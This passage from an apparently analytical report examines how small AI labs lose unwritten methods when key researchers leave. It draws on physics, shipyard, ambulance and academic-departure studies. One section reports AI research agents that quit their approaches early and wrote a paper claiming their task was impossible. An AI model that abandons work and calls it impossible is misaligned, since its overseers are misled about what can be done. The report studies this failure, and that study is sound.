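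Collins interviewed the Glasgow team and watched its experiments. Its members had spent a week in Moscow in 1998, and a Russian physicist, whom Collins calls Checkhov, had then worked in Glasgow for a week. Neither visit produced a high Q. Checkhov returned in 1999, and after another week of long days the team measured a Q of more than 100 million. One member later repeated the result at Stanford with no Russian present, so the skill had moved with the people who learned it.

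Much of what the visitor taught sounds trivial. The crystal hung in a loop, and any friction there drained its vibration. Glasgow had used steel piano wire for the loop, while Checkhov used fine Chinese silk thread with a little grease. A book by the Russian group mentioned pork fat, but no text could convey the right amount, and Checkhov often greased the thread by running it across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. He also taught the Glasgow team patience. When several runs gave the same low reading, they had tended to believe it by lunchtime, whereas Checkhov would go on making tiny adjustments for days.

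Collins drew on this last lesson to suggest that papers report how many attempts a result took at first and how many it still takes, because newcomers who expect quick success will give up too early. In AI, a lab that knew a training method usually fails the first thirty times might not abandon it after five.

Taber's review treats this kind of craft knowledge as collective. That seems too strong for the sapphire case. Once the Glasgow team knew what to ask about, they could put most of it into words, and Collins does so in his article, including the trick of greasing the thread by rubbing it on the nose.

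### Bombs on paper

*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) uses historical records and weapons designers' recollections to argue that tacit knowledge is crucial to making a nuclear bomb. If design work stopped and the old designers had no successors to teach, nuclear weapons would, in a qualified sense, be uninvented. Building them again would be closer to reinventing them than to copying them.

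The two sociologists wrote in The Independent that the physicists of the Manhattan Project at first expected the hard part to be producing enough plutonium or enriched uranium. Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised Edward Teller not to join the new laboratory at Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy. Los Alamos eventually needed several thousand staff, many of them for engineering work that the physicists had underestimated.

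Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes a later American experiment in which the Livermore laboratory recruited three young physicists who knew nothing about weapons work, gave them only unclassified material, and asked them for a credible design. They produced one, but they did not have to build it, so the experiment did not test the engineering that had occupied Los Alamos. The open literature was enough for a plan, which is roughly what a good AI paper also provides.

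### What goes unwritten in AI

Unlike a laser, software can be copied exactly. If Ruth's lab has her code, data and settings, it can train her last model again and should get something very close to it. This is the best reason to doubt that the physics cases apply to AI labs. But her colleagues have trouble when they want to change something, because her files contain her final choices and few of the alternatives she rejected.

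A recipe for a model's training data might specify 8 percent mathematics without recording whether 4 percent did almost as well or 12 percent ruined the model's writing. The lab needs to know this if a source becomes unavailable or the next model is much larger. Similarly, when the error suddenly jumps during training, a researcher can wait, skip the data that caused it, lower the learning rate or return to an earlier checkpoint. The log records her choice but may omit her reason, for example that she waited because she had seen the same jump twice before and knew it would pass.

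Papers also leave out most failed experiments. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from a research institute that tracks AI progress, reports that AI labs spend most of their computing budget on experiments. Even MiniMax and Zhipu AI, two Chinese companies that can draw on other people's discoveries, spend much more on experiments than on the final training of their models. A researcher who remembers which experiments led nowhere can save her lab the cost of repeating them.

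Evaluation results need interpreting too. The newsletter Interconnects points out that standard comparisons test coding ability with a very simple set-up, while developers train their models inside dedicated coding tools. A low score may therefore reflect the set-up more than the model. A lab where nobody knows this could spend a month trying to fix a weakness the model doesn't have.

Nearly all of this knowledge is relational. Ruth could have written it down, but she would have had to guess which of several thousand small facts her successors would need.

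### Thirty-seven small choices

Reinforcement learning has a well-documented example from before the current generation of models. In this kind of training, a program tries actions, receives rewards and adjusts itself to earn more of them, but large adjustments can destroy what it has already learned. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which OpenAI researchers published in 2017, discourages large adjustments with a central formula that fits on one line. The formula divides the probability that the new version of the program gives to an action by the probability that the old version gave it, and removes the incentive to push that ratio outside a narrow band, typically 0.8 to 1.2.

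*The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization* (ICLR Blog Track, 2022) opens with an imaginary master's student, Jon, who reads the PPO paper and finds it "pretty straightforward". He soon gets his own version to balance a pole on a cart. The post then lists everything else he would need to know for the more interesting tasks he tries next. Costa Huang, then a graduate researcher, and his co-authors wrote it because people had found PPO's published results hard to reproduce.

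*The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization* catalogues the choices made in versions of OpenAI's code. Of the 37 details, 13 are general, 9 concern Atari games, 9 concern continuous control (such as moving a robot's joints), 5 apply to networks with a memory, and 1 applies to tasks that require several separate choices at each step. None of them looks like a discovery. They include running many copies of a game at once, shrinking the learning rate as training proceeds, and setting the network's initial weights in a particular way.

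Details that papers omit or treat as minor can matter a great deal. In *Implementation Matters in Deep RL*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues compared PPO with an older method, TRPO. They found that most of PPO's advantage in reward came not from the published formula but from optimisations that appeared only in the code or that papers described as secondary.

In *Details of implementation of machine learning algorithms* (2022), a post on the statistician's blog that publicised Huang's work, Ben Bales writes that reinforcement learning results can be hard to reproduce even when researchers share their code, because the code contains so many details that nobody has explained in words. A newcomer can read all of it without being able to tell which lines are essential.

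Such knowledge can also stop being tacit, as it did with PPO. Outsiders recovered the details from public code, and within five years of PPO's publication anyone could read a catalogue of them. Jon could also have used a ready-made library, Stable-Baselines3, without thinking about them. Collins describes this as a normal stage in science, in which people package a difficult procedure in "turnkey" form. So a research leader's unwritten methods are most valuable while they are new, and a lab that loses her loses a lead that would eventually have shrunk anyway as other people published.

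### How quickly rivals catch up

The leading AI companies don't stay years ahead, as they would if AI methods were as hard to pass on as the sapphire measurement. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The gap was 8 points, about the same as the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

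The lag varies with the date and the kind of test. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, it averaged about three months in October 2025, while a separate comparison of hacking and other cyber skills in October 2026 found a lag of six to seven months. *How far behind are open models?* compares public benchmarks with private ones, which developers cannot tune their models to pass, and suggests the public ones understate the lag by almost a factor of two. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, write that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's celebrated R1 model, but that newer open models can do many of the coding jobs that customers pay Anthropic for. Even if the true lag is eight months or a year, it is very short compared with the delays among Collins's physicists.

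The essay *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes two cases of fast rebuilding. After OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, several other labs produced reasoning models within months, in some cases with several times less computing power. A small team of academics also came close to reproducing DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release, using limited public information. The AlphaFold case is more informative about small labs because the team had neither a large company's budget nor, apparently, the inventors' help. It comes closest to the test proposed earlier for this premise, in which outsiders match a lab's model from the public record alone, although the team did not quite match AlphaFold 2's quality.

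Part of the explanation may be that the announcement itself helps other labs. Epoch compares it to the four-minute mile, because once one lab has shown that something is possible, others put serious effort into it. A physicist similarly told Collins that "once you know it will go you can do it" when discussing the helium–neon laser, which takes so much patience to start that a newcomer would doubt it could work at all.

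Still, rivals that catch up quickly may not have rebuilt the methods unaided. Epoch notes that ideas spread partly through researchers changing employers and talking to friends. Companies can also train a model on the answers of a better one, usually called distillation, which transfers some of its abilities without revealing how its makers produced them. Epoch estimates that about 4 billion tokens of answers are enough to distil DeepSeek's R1, and that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic has accused MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot of distilling Claude. The essay adds that distillation probably cannot supply reasoning ability across many kinds of task, and that a company needs its own large-scale reinforcement learning for that. But because of distillation, a company's model can be four months behind a rival's while its understanding of the methods is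 further behind.

### Why small labs are a different case

The companies that catch up are poor only compared with the leading labs. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, yet those two companies could still afford large programmes of experiments, which is how a lab finds out what a rival has not disclosed. A university group trying to rediscover a training method can make far fewer attempts.

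Small labs benefit from the same leaks. They can read DeepSeek's papers and distil from stronger models, as the Olmo 3 team did. Epoch reports that Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on about one-sixth as many tokens, though distillation was only part of how it was trained. If Ruth was the only person at her lab who understood a new form of reinforcement learning, there is a fair chance that somebody else will publish a usable account within a year.

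Nobody outside a lab will publish an account of its data pipeline or explain why one of its tests gives misleading scores. Competition among companies makes general methods public, but it has no effect on knowledge that only one lab needs. The academics who nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2 also still had their own leaders, whereas a lab that has just lost its best people must rebuild without them. How well organisations cope with that loss is a separate question from how much knowledge was unwritten.

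### Whether AI agents can fill the gaps

AI agents (models that can run programs and work through long tasks by themselves) might change this if they could recover unwritten methods from papers and code. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), built by OpenAI researchers, tests this directly. Agents had to reproduce 20 prominent papers from a 2024 machine-learning conference from scratch, which meant understanding each paper, writing the code and running the experiments. The researchers worked with the papers' authors to divide the task into 8,316 separately graded parts. The best agent, which used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 21.0 percent, and no model beat the machine-learning PhDs who attempted some of the same papers.

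That result is from April 2025 and is a poor guide to what agents can do now, because several generations of models have appeared since. Later PaperBench scores should also be read carefully, because some researchers use a cheaper variant that, as *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025) explains, grades the code without running it. An agent could score well on this variant and still miss the sort of detail that made PPO work.

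*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) set a harder task with newer models. It took the main research questions from two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet public. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data no longer resembles a model's training data. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days to answer each question, with $3,000 of model use, rented chips and full web access. The original authors then graded the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

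The agents handled the engineering without human help, except for one bug in the software that ran them. They repaired rented machines that kept crashing, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote up the results in two papers. Nine of the eleven collaborators who made a prediction beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix. But the authors firmly rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

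The agents went wrong mostly in judgement. The one working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other gave up on six approaches within fourteen hours, with about 110 hours left, and wrote a paper arguing that the task was impossible. Both rejected reasonable ideas after testing them on small, artificial or hand-picked data. Their AI reviewers raised many of the same objections as the human experts but listed the fatal ones alongside minor complaints, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. They had the criticisms in writing but could not tell which ones should have made them start again. The ability to tell is close to what Collins means by collective knowledge.

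Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew they were reading an AI's work. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. When they repeated one of the two tasks with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it failed in much the same ways. They could not test Anthropic's stronger Fable 5 because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in AI research. They plan further tests with newer models.

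A lab that has lost its leader has an easier task than the one in this experiment, because it has her code, her logs and a finished model to check against. Its task is closer to reproducing published research, which Kirgis and colleagues say agents now do far better than they did two years ago. Ruth's former colleagues could probably get an agent to run her old pipeline and repeat her experiments. Letting the agent decide what to train next would be riskier, since a bad choice could waste weeks of expensive computing.

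## What an organisation loses when key people leave

If Ruth took the offer, her colleagues would still have her code and folders, but they would have to work out for themselves which of her old decisions still made sense. The third premise is that a small lab cannot quickly rebuild what it loses this way. Nobody seems to have followed a set of AI labs through such losses and timed their recovery, but economists and psychologists have studied similar losses in shipyards, ambulance firms, universities and software projects. They generally found that losing one important person does lasting but moderate damage, mostly to the people who worked closely with her. A group hire can do far more damage, because everyone who knew a particular thing may leave at once.

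### Where an organisation keeps what it knows

Institutional memory is what an organisation can still recall and use after particular members leave. In *Organizational Memory* (1991), James Walsh and Gerardo Ungson gave a widely accepted account of where organisations store it.

Walsh and Ungson began with individuals, who keep knowledge in their memories and notes. Culture stores knowledge as shared habits of thought, such as a lab's suspicion of any test score that looks too good. They used "transformations" for the procedures that turn inputs into outputs, such as a script that filters web text, in which each rule preserves somebody's past judgement about what to throw away. Structures are roles and lines of responsibility. If someone has to approve every dataset before training starts, the lab will go on checking datasets after the person who first saw the need has left. Ecology means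 the physical workplace, for instance a seating plan that puts the data team within earshot of the people who run evaluations. Archives outside the organisation also hold knowledge, and these include former employees, whom the lab may still be able to contact.

On this account, Ruth's departure empties one store and leaves the others mostly full. Her lab's script will filter text exactly as before, even if nobody still there can explain its rules. But the other stores depend on somebody to label the experiment logs, keep the links working and think of looking there. In a lab of sixty people, Ruth may well have been the person who did this.

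### Knowing whom to ask

A team also has a transactive memory, its members' shared knowledge of who knows what. The psychologist Daniel Wegner first analysed it in couples. If one partner keeps track of birthdays and the other of the insurance, together they can draw on more information than either could remember alone, provided each knows what to ask the other.

In *Group Versus Individual Training and Group-Performance*, Liang, Moreland and Argote (1995) taught people to assemble transistor radios, either in groups or individually. A week later, everyone worked in groups of three to recall the procedure and then build a radio. People who had trained in a group kept the same partners, while those who had trained alone joined new groups. The groups that had trained together remembered more of the procedure and built better radios.

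The researchers then looked for transactive memory in videotapes of the groups. They rated how much members specialised in remembering different steps, how smoothly they worked together, and how much they trusted each other's knowledge of the radio. Transactive memory explained most of the benefit of training together.

To check whether training in a group simply makes people better at teamwork, Moreland, Argote and Krishnan (1996), in *Socially Shared Cognition at Work*, trained some people in groups and then reshuffled them before the test. The reshuffled groups did about as badly as people who had trained alone, so the advantage came from knowing those particular partners, and people could not take it with them to a new group. Lewis and Herndon (2011) report that later studies, in workplaces as well as laboratories, have consistently found better performance in groups with stronger transactive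 memory.

If only Ruth leaves, her colleagues at least know which questions they used to ask her. If most of her team goes with her, the remaining staff may not even know which questions the team handled. The replacements, however able, start out like the strangers in the experiment. It is unclear how long this lasts in a real lab, because the radio-builders had only one session to get to know each other, while a lab has months and a code history that names who wrote each line.

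### A model of forgetting

Economists who study factories describe the same problem with a short equation:

K(t) = λK(t−1) + q(t)

K(t) is the organisation's stock of useful knowledge at the end of month t. Economists usually measure it in units of past production, such as ships built. K(t−1) is the stock a month earlier, and q(t) is the experience the organisation gains during the month. λ (lambda) is the share of last month's stock that is still useful this month, so 1 − λ is the monthly rate of forgetting. If λ equals 1, the organisation forgets nothing and K is the total of everything it has built.

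The result depends heavily on λ. Suppose a shipyard stops work, so that q is zero. If it forgets 25 percent of its knowledge a month, it keeps 0.75 of it after one month and 0.75 to the twelfth power, or about 3 percent, after a year. If it forgets 5 percent a month, it keeps 0.95 to the twelfth power, or about 54 percent, after a year. The shipyard loses half its knowledge in about ten weeks at the faster rate and in more than thirteen months at the slower one.

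But a yard that forgets quickly can also rebuild quickly, which complicates the third premise. When an organisation works at a steady pace, its stock of experience levels off at q/(1 − λ), where each month's learning replaces each month's forgetting. That level is four months of experience if it forgets 25 percent a month, and twenty months if it forgets 5 percent. Suppose a lab loses its whole stock overnight but keeps learning at the old pace. After a year, roughly the interval between the OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 papers, it would have regained 97 percent of its former level at the faster rate of forgetting but only 46 percent at the slower one. So a lab whose knowledge goes out of date quickly has less to lose when people leave. The calculation is optimistic, though, because it assumes that the remaining staff learn as fast as they did when their leaders were there.

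### What the shipyards forgot

The most famous estimates of λ come from the American yards that built Liberty ships, cargo vessels of a standard design, during the Second World War. In *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings*, Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple (1990) used production records to estimate how much of a yard's past experience still helped it, and concluded that the yards forgot very quickly. César Hidalgo, quoted in kingcnut's *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, gives their estimate as 15 to 25 percent a month.

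Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, used primary sources in the National Archives to build a more detailed dataset, which let him control for changes in what each yard was building. A yard that switches to an unfamiliar kind of ship needs more labour for a while, and in less detailed data this looks like forgetting. His estimates of the forgetting rate were much lower than the earlier ones, and he concluded that the true rate "may well be zero". Hidalgo puts Thompson's estimates at 3 to 6 percent a month and says that an idle yard would lose half its knowledge in about a year. That is right for 6 percent, but at 3 percent the yard would still have about 69 percent of its knowledge after a year.

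Researchers have had a similar argument about aircraft. Lanier Benkard's *Learning and Forgetting* (2000) estimated that Lockheed kept about 61 percent of its production experience from one year to the next, a loss of about 4 percent a month. According to a Minneapolis Fed article, *Is Forgetting a Problem*, Morris Kleiner and two colleagues argued that economists had overstated forgetting and that simpler disruptions could explain much of the rise in costs. Two of the three had analysed the costs of the MD-80 airliner at McDonnell Douglas in the 1980s, so they knew what happened on an assembly line when production slowed.

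Even if the yards did lose knowledge, departing workers may not have been the reason. Argote and her co-authors tested whether hiring and departures helped explain changes in productivity and found no significant effect. This weakens the shipyards as evidence about Ruth. But the yards had split shipbuilding into narrow jobs that a newcomer could learn quickly, so one welder could replace another. Few people planned the work, so their departures would barely affect a count of everyone who left.

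The same study found that yards that started production later were more productive from the outset than the early yards had been, evidently because they had learned from them. But once a yard was running, it no longer seemed to benefit from what other yards learned. An AI lab's remaining staff can likewise learn general methods from other labs, but not how their own data pipeline works.

### How much of the forgetting comes from departures

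Another weakness of the shipyard studies was that they had data on how much each yard had built but not on how much each worker had done, so their model treated the experience of people who had left as if it were still in the yard. *On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting* (David and Brachet, 2011) avoided this assumption by using Mississippi ambulance records that linked each emergency to the paramedics who attended it.

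Their version of the model has three numbers in place of one. λ is again the share of knowledge that carries over from one period to the next, but only for people who stay. γ (gamma) is the share of a departed employee's experience that the firm keeps, for example in its records or in the habits of the people she trained. μ (mu) is the value of a newcomer's current experience compared with a veteran's. If γ equals λ and μ equals 1, the firm loses no more knowledge when people leave than when they stay. If γ is zero, the firm loses everything a person knows when she leaves.

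Suppose, with invented numbers, that Ruth has 100 units of experience, λ is 0.95 and γ is 0.6. If she stayed, she would forget 5 units by the end of the month. If she leaves, the lab keeps only 60 units, so it loses another 35 because of her departure. If a veteran adds 5 units a month and her replacement's experience counts half as much, the lab loses a further 2.5 units. In this example, the lab could do little about ordinary forgetting, but it could keep a good deal more experience by raising γ.

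David and Brachet applied the model to ambulance calls for injuries between 1991 and 2005. They found both kinds of loss, and estimated that staff turnover caused twice as much loss as the fading of individual paramedics' skills, or about two-thirds of the total.

David and Brachet point out that an ambulance firm may suffer more from turnover than other organisations, partly because it has to send whichever crew is free and nearby and so cannot match the hardest cases to the most experienced people. Ruth's lab, by contrast, could give its most delicate work to whoever understood it best. David and Brachet also argue that turnover does less harm where technology changes quickly, because the departing person's knowledge would soon have gone out of date anyway. That surely applies to much of what an AI researcher knows. But they expect more damage where a firm fails to record its experience,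 and small AI labs leave a great deal unrecorded.

### People who lost a close collaborator

Several economists have studied the effects of losing a leading researcher by looking at unexpected deaths, because the timing of these deaths has little to do with how well the researcher's colleagues were doing.

*Superstar Extinction* (Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Jialan Wang, 2010) traced the collaborators of 112 eminent life scientists who died prematurely and unexpectedly. The collaborators' quality-adjusted output of papers fell by 5 to 8 percent on average afterwards and did not recover. The losses were concentrated among collaborators whose ideas were similar to those of the scientist who died. Having worked in the same place or been socially close made less difference.

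A fall of 5 to 8 percent is smaller than talk of irreplaceable scientists would suggest, though it is an average over all of a star's coauthors, including those who rarely wrote with the star. Each star had many coauthors, so these small falls add up. The figure also excludes the papers the star would have written, which for a lab would be a large part of the loss.

*Team-Specific Capital and Innovation* (Xavier Jaravel, Neviana Petkova and Alex Bell, 2018) linked US tax records to patents from 1996 to 2012 and compared ordinary inventors whose co-inventor had died young with similar inventors whose co-inventor had not. Eight years after the death, the surviving inventors earned 4 percent less and had 15 percent fewer patents, weighted by citations.

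The three economists found that the effect came from close-knit teams, where collaborations had become more valuable the longer people worked together. They also considered disruption to the firm and the survivors' loss of useful contacts or a more able mentor, but none of these was the main cause. Their finding fits the radio experiment, in which people also lost something that belonged to the partnership and not to either partner. It is also the clearest evidence that such losses can last. A small lab that took eight years to recover from a departure would miss several generations of models.

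### The professors whom the Nazis dismissed

Losing a group of researchers to another company is more like a mass dismissal than a single death. In 1933 the new Nazi government began dismissing Jewish and politically unwelcome scholars from German universities. Some departments lost many of their best people within months, while others lost nobody. Fabian Waldinger used this difference to measure the effect on those who remained.

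In *Quality Matters* (2010), Waldinger studied doctoral students in mathematics, a subject in which the Nazi government dismissed about 18 percent of professors. Students in the worst-hit departments did much worse afterwards. He estimated that a fall of one standard deviation in the quality of a department's professors (a large but not extreme change) lowered a student's chance of publishing the dissertation in a top journal by 13 percentage points and the chance of ever becoming a full professor by 10 points.

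In *Peer Effects in Science* (2012), Waldinger studied established physicists, chemists and mathematicians who had kept their posts but lost brilliant colleagues. He found no sign that their output fell, whether he counted losses across the whole department or only within their specialism.

The two results are compatible if most professors worked on problems of their own. A chemist could carry on after the chemist next door had gone, but a student could not carry on without the supervisor who chose her problems and checked her proofs. The study of life scientists who died also found that the damage to colleagues depended more on whether they had shared ideas with the dead scientist than on whether they had worked in the same building. People who build a language model depend on one another much as students depend on a supervisor, because one person's training run needs another's data. So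 the finding about established professors probably gives little reassurance to an AI lab, although it might apply to a university department where each group works separately.

Waldinger later compared the dismissals with the Allied bombing of university buildings. *Bombs, Brains, and Science* (2016) reports that losing 10 percent of its scientists lowered a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, compared with 0.05 for losing 10 percent of its buildings. The bombed departments recovered once they had rebuilt, but those that had lost scientists were still behind decades later. Part of the reason is that a department with fewer good scientists produces less good science, even if nobody else's work suffers. But the lasting gap also means that those universities failed to hire people as good as the ones they had lost, and a small lab competing with Meta's salaries could have the same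 trouble.

### AI professors and their students' companies

Only one of these lines of research concerns AI directly. Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin counted AI professors who left North American universities for companies. The *2021 AI Index Report* (2021), Stanford HAI's annual collection of AI statistics, gives their counts as 42 departures in 2018 and 33 in 2019. Twenty-eight of the 33 had tenure. Carnegie Mellon University lost the most professors between 2004 and 2019 (16), followed by the Georgia Institute of Technology (14) and the University of Washington (12). These numbers are small next to the thousands of researchers in the payroll studies, but nearly all of these professors would have been running a research group.

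*Measurement in AI Policy* (Mishra, Clark and Perrault, 2020) reports that Jin, at a 2019 workshop, described the departures as growing exponentially since 2010 and predicted that they would reduce the number of future AI entrepreneurs. There were fewer departures in 2019 than in 2018, so the exponential growth had at least paused. The prediction about entrepreneurs has more support. In *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship* (2024), Gofman and Jin found that students from the affected universities founded fewer AI start-ups and raised less money for them. An early draft estimated that a one-standard-deviation increase in the departures of tenured professors four to six years before the students graduated reduced the number of AI entrepreneurs by 13 percent.

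The pair found clear effects when the departing professors had tenure, taught at top universities or specialised in deep learning, the approach behind today's language models. They think the most likely explanation is that students learned less about AI because their would-be teachers had left. A university that loses professors may also have other problems that discourage its students, but after testing for this, the pair judged that city-wide or university-wide problems were unlikely to explain the result.

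The number of start-ups is only a rough guide to what a research group has lost, because it doesn't measure whether the group could still do its own research. But it does show that the harm took several years to appear. A university that counted its papers the year after a departure would miss most of this harm, since the affected students had barely begun their courses.

### When newcomers move in

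Departures can also make room for other people. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) tracked the small fields in which 452 eminent life scientists were working when they died. After a star's death, former collaborators published about a fifth fewer papers in the field, while people who had never worked with the star published almost 9 percent more. An unusually large share of the outsiders' papers became highly cited, and they drew on different earlier research than the collaborators' papers did.

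The economists' explanation is that outsiders had been reluctant to challenge a leader in her own field. A famous scientist can discourage them without deliberately blocking anyone. If she and her friends referee most of the papers in the field, someone with a different approach may reasonably decide to work elsewhere.

Something similar could happen inside Ruth's lab. A junior colleague whose idea for a data mix she had always turned down might now get to try it, and might be right. For the field, this finding is a serious objection to the assumption that every departure is a net loss. But the gains in the study went to a field, and the newcomers could have been working anywhere. A nonprofit that has lost its language-model team is not much better off if a group in another country takes up the subject. A leader who moves to a large company also doesn't necessarily leave the field open to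 newcomers. She may publish far less, but she may also have a much bigger budget for pursuing the same ideas.

### How a job offer differs from a death

Economists like to study deaths because their timing usually has little to do with how an organisation is doing. A company, by contrast, approaches a researcher because her work is going well, and she is more likely to accept if her lab is running out of money. If the lab then declines, her departure may have been the cause, or the lab may have been about to decline anyway. A simple comparison of labs before and after a hire would therefore prove little, which makes the studies of deaths and dismissals useful even though the research leaders in this report were hired away.

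In some respects a death does more damage, because a scientist who dies suddenly hands nothing over and can't answer questions afterwards. Ruth would probably give a few weeks' notice. She could explain her data rules to a successor and answer the occasional question later, as far as her new contract allowed. Microsoft even agreed that some of the people it hired from Inflection would support their old company for a while.

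In other ways, losing a leader to a job offer is worse than losing her to death. Ruth can recruit her friends, and her new employer has already asked for their names. Those who stay may also start to wonder whether they should look for other jobs. When a scientist dies, colleagues often try to finish her projects, but if she joins a competitor, they may decide that the project has no future.

The dismissals Waldinger studied removed many people at once, which makes them the better guide to a group hire. Their setting was far worse than anything in the AI industry, and the dismissed professors could hardly come back to help. Because he compared departments within the same country, the general hardship of German academic life after 1933 should mostly cancel out. It still seems unwise to apply his percentages to a lab in Seattle.

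### Five people out of twenty

A group hire differs from the same number of separate departures. If a lab of twenty people loses five, it keeps a piece of knowledge, such as how to restart a particular kind of failed training run, as long as at least one person who has it stays.

Suppose first that the five leave at random. If one person has the knowledge, the chance that she is among them is 5 in 20, or 25 percent. If two people have it, the lab loses it only if both leave, and the chance of that is 5/20 × 4/19, or 5.3 percent. With three people, the chance that all of them leave is 5/20 × 4/19 × 3/18, or 0.9 percent.

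If a company hires five members of a six-person team and nobody outside the team has the knowledge, the lab keeps it only if the remaining member has it.

| People who have the knowledge | Chance of losing it if five of the twenty leave at random | Chance of losing it if five of the six-person team leave |
|---|---|---|
| One | 25% | 83% |
| Two | 5.3% | 67% |
| Three | 0.9% | 50% |

Having three people who hold the knowledge almost eliminates the risk of losing it when people leave one at a time, but the lab still has an even chance of losing it in a group hire. Sharing knowledge within a team therefore gives little protection when the team leaves together. A single holder elsewhere in the lab would have preserved it in every group-hire case.

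The calculation assumes that people know a thing either completely or not at all, which is rarely true, and it leaves out the lab's files, which may help the person who stays. It also assumes that the recruiter chooses five people out of six at random. In practice, the company will want the most experienced members, so the person left behind is likely to be the newest or the one whose work overlapped least with the rest. The risk in a group hire could easily be higher than the figure in the table.

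### Software projects that lost their main developers

A software project's "truck factor" is the smallest number of developers who would have to be hit by a truck, or just quit, before the project stalled. In *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors* (2016), Guilherme Avelino and colleagues estimated this number for 133 popular projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. They used each project's history to identify each file's main authors, then removed the most important developers one by one until more than half of the files had no author left. In 65 percent of the projects, this took no more than two people.

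Three years later, Avelino and a partly different group of co-authors studied how often such losses happen. *On the Abandonment and Survival of Open Source Projects* (2019) covers 1,932 popular GitHub projects. In 315 of them, or 16 percent, all the core developers had stopped contributing. New developers took over 128 of these, about 41 percent, and kept them going.

This is useful evidence about fully open AI labs, because open-source projects also publish their code and its full history of changes. The public record was evidently enough for strangers to rescue many projects, though not most of them. In a survey, the people who had stepped in said they had mostly done so because they used the software themselves. Their main obstacles were lack of time and difficulty getting permission to change the official code. The second is a problem of authority more than knowledge, and a lab with a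 functioning board could resolve it quickly.

Some of the abandoned projects may have been finished and needed nobody to take over. The sample also contains only popular projects, and obscure ones would probably have done worse because they had fewer users who might volunteer. A language model is harder still for volunteers to take over, because they can't pay to run 1,024 Nvidia chips for 47 days, whereas they can maintain a small program on a laptop. If Ruth's whole team left, outsiders could study and adapt its last model, but her lab could train the next one only if it still had the money and could find people who knew how.

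## Which knowledge in small labs matters for safety

If Ruth's whole team left, her lab might never train another good model. This would matter for safety only if the team knew things that help make AI systems less harmful. The fourth premise is that some of the lost knowledge is of this kind. There is good evidence that small labs have helped uncover harmful behaviour in AI models. But most of that evidence depends on things the labs published, such as training data, which remain available whoever leaves. The evidence that departing people take safety-relevant knowledge with them is much weaker.

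### Four kinds of safety-relevant knowledge

A lab's staff know what went into their model's training data, what odd events occurred during training and how the model tends to fail. A fully open lab publishes the data and the code, while a start-up selling a chatbot usually publishes neither. Even an open lab may not record its staff's suspicions. Suppose a researcher notices that the lab's model gives dangerous advice when a user claims to be a nurse, and plans to investigate after the next release. If she leaves first, her colleagues may build a medical product on that model without knowing about the problem.

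Staff also know how to evaluate a model, attack it to find failures (red-teaming) and work out what happens inside it (interpretability). Researchers write most of this down because their careers depend on publishing it. The three main machine-learning conferences accepted about 2,300 papers on AI safety between 2019 and 2026, 657 of them on interpretability, and safety's share of all accepted papers rose from 0.3 to 8.3 percent. These figures are approximate because a language model sorted the papers by title and abstract. A lab that loses an interpretability researcher can therefore look for somebody else who has read the same literature.

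Papers are less reliable about which methods fail. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) reports failures more openly than most papers. The team, based mostly at the interpretability company Goodfire, tried several ways to stop a model learning bad habits from its training data. One was inoculation prompting, in which developers add an instruction during training that asks for the unwanted behaviour, so that the model doesn't pick it up as a general habit. The team tried using this to protect a model's refusals of harmful requests, but dropped it because they couldn't get consistent improvements. Another technique worked well only after they changed how they applied it. If the team hadn't published these results, the knowledge would have left with the people who ran the tests.

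Labs probably do worst at recording the reasons for their safeguards and release decisions. For example, a research leader might add a filter after an early version of a model writes working malware for a tester, even though the filter lowers the model's coding score by two points. A successor who knows what the filter does and how much it lowers the score, but not why the leader added it, might reasonably remove it. Similarly, if nobody remembers why the team once held back a model, the lab may release a very similar one a year later.

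Finally, people at a lab have working relations with outside testers and government officials. A contract can set out what a tester may see, but not which engineer will answer a question on a Sunday or whether an official will take a warning seriously. If other companies' security teams knew only Ruth, her successor may report a serious flaw and wait weeks for a reply. Organisations can make such trust depend less on individuals. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that METR has publicly explained how it protects confidential information, so a company can base its trust on more than its opinion of one evaluator.

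### Why safety researchers need fully open models

Anyone can test a finished model for bad behaviour, and anyone with its weights can examine its internals. But to find out what in its training caused the behaviour, researchers usually need the training data and the checkpoints from before and after the behaviour appeared. They can then alter the suspect data, repeat the training and see whether the behaviour goes away.

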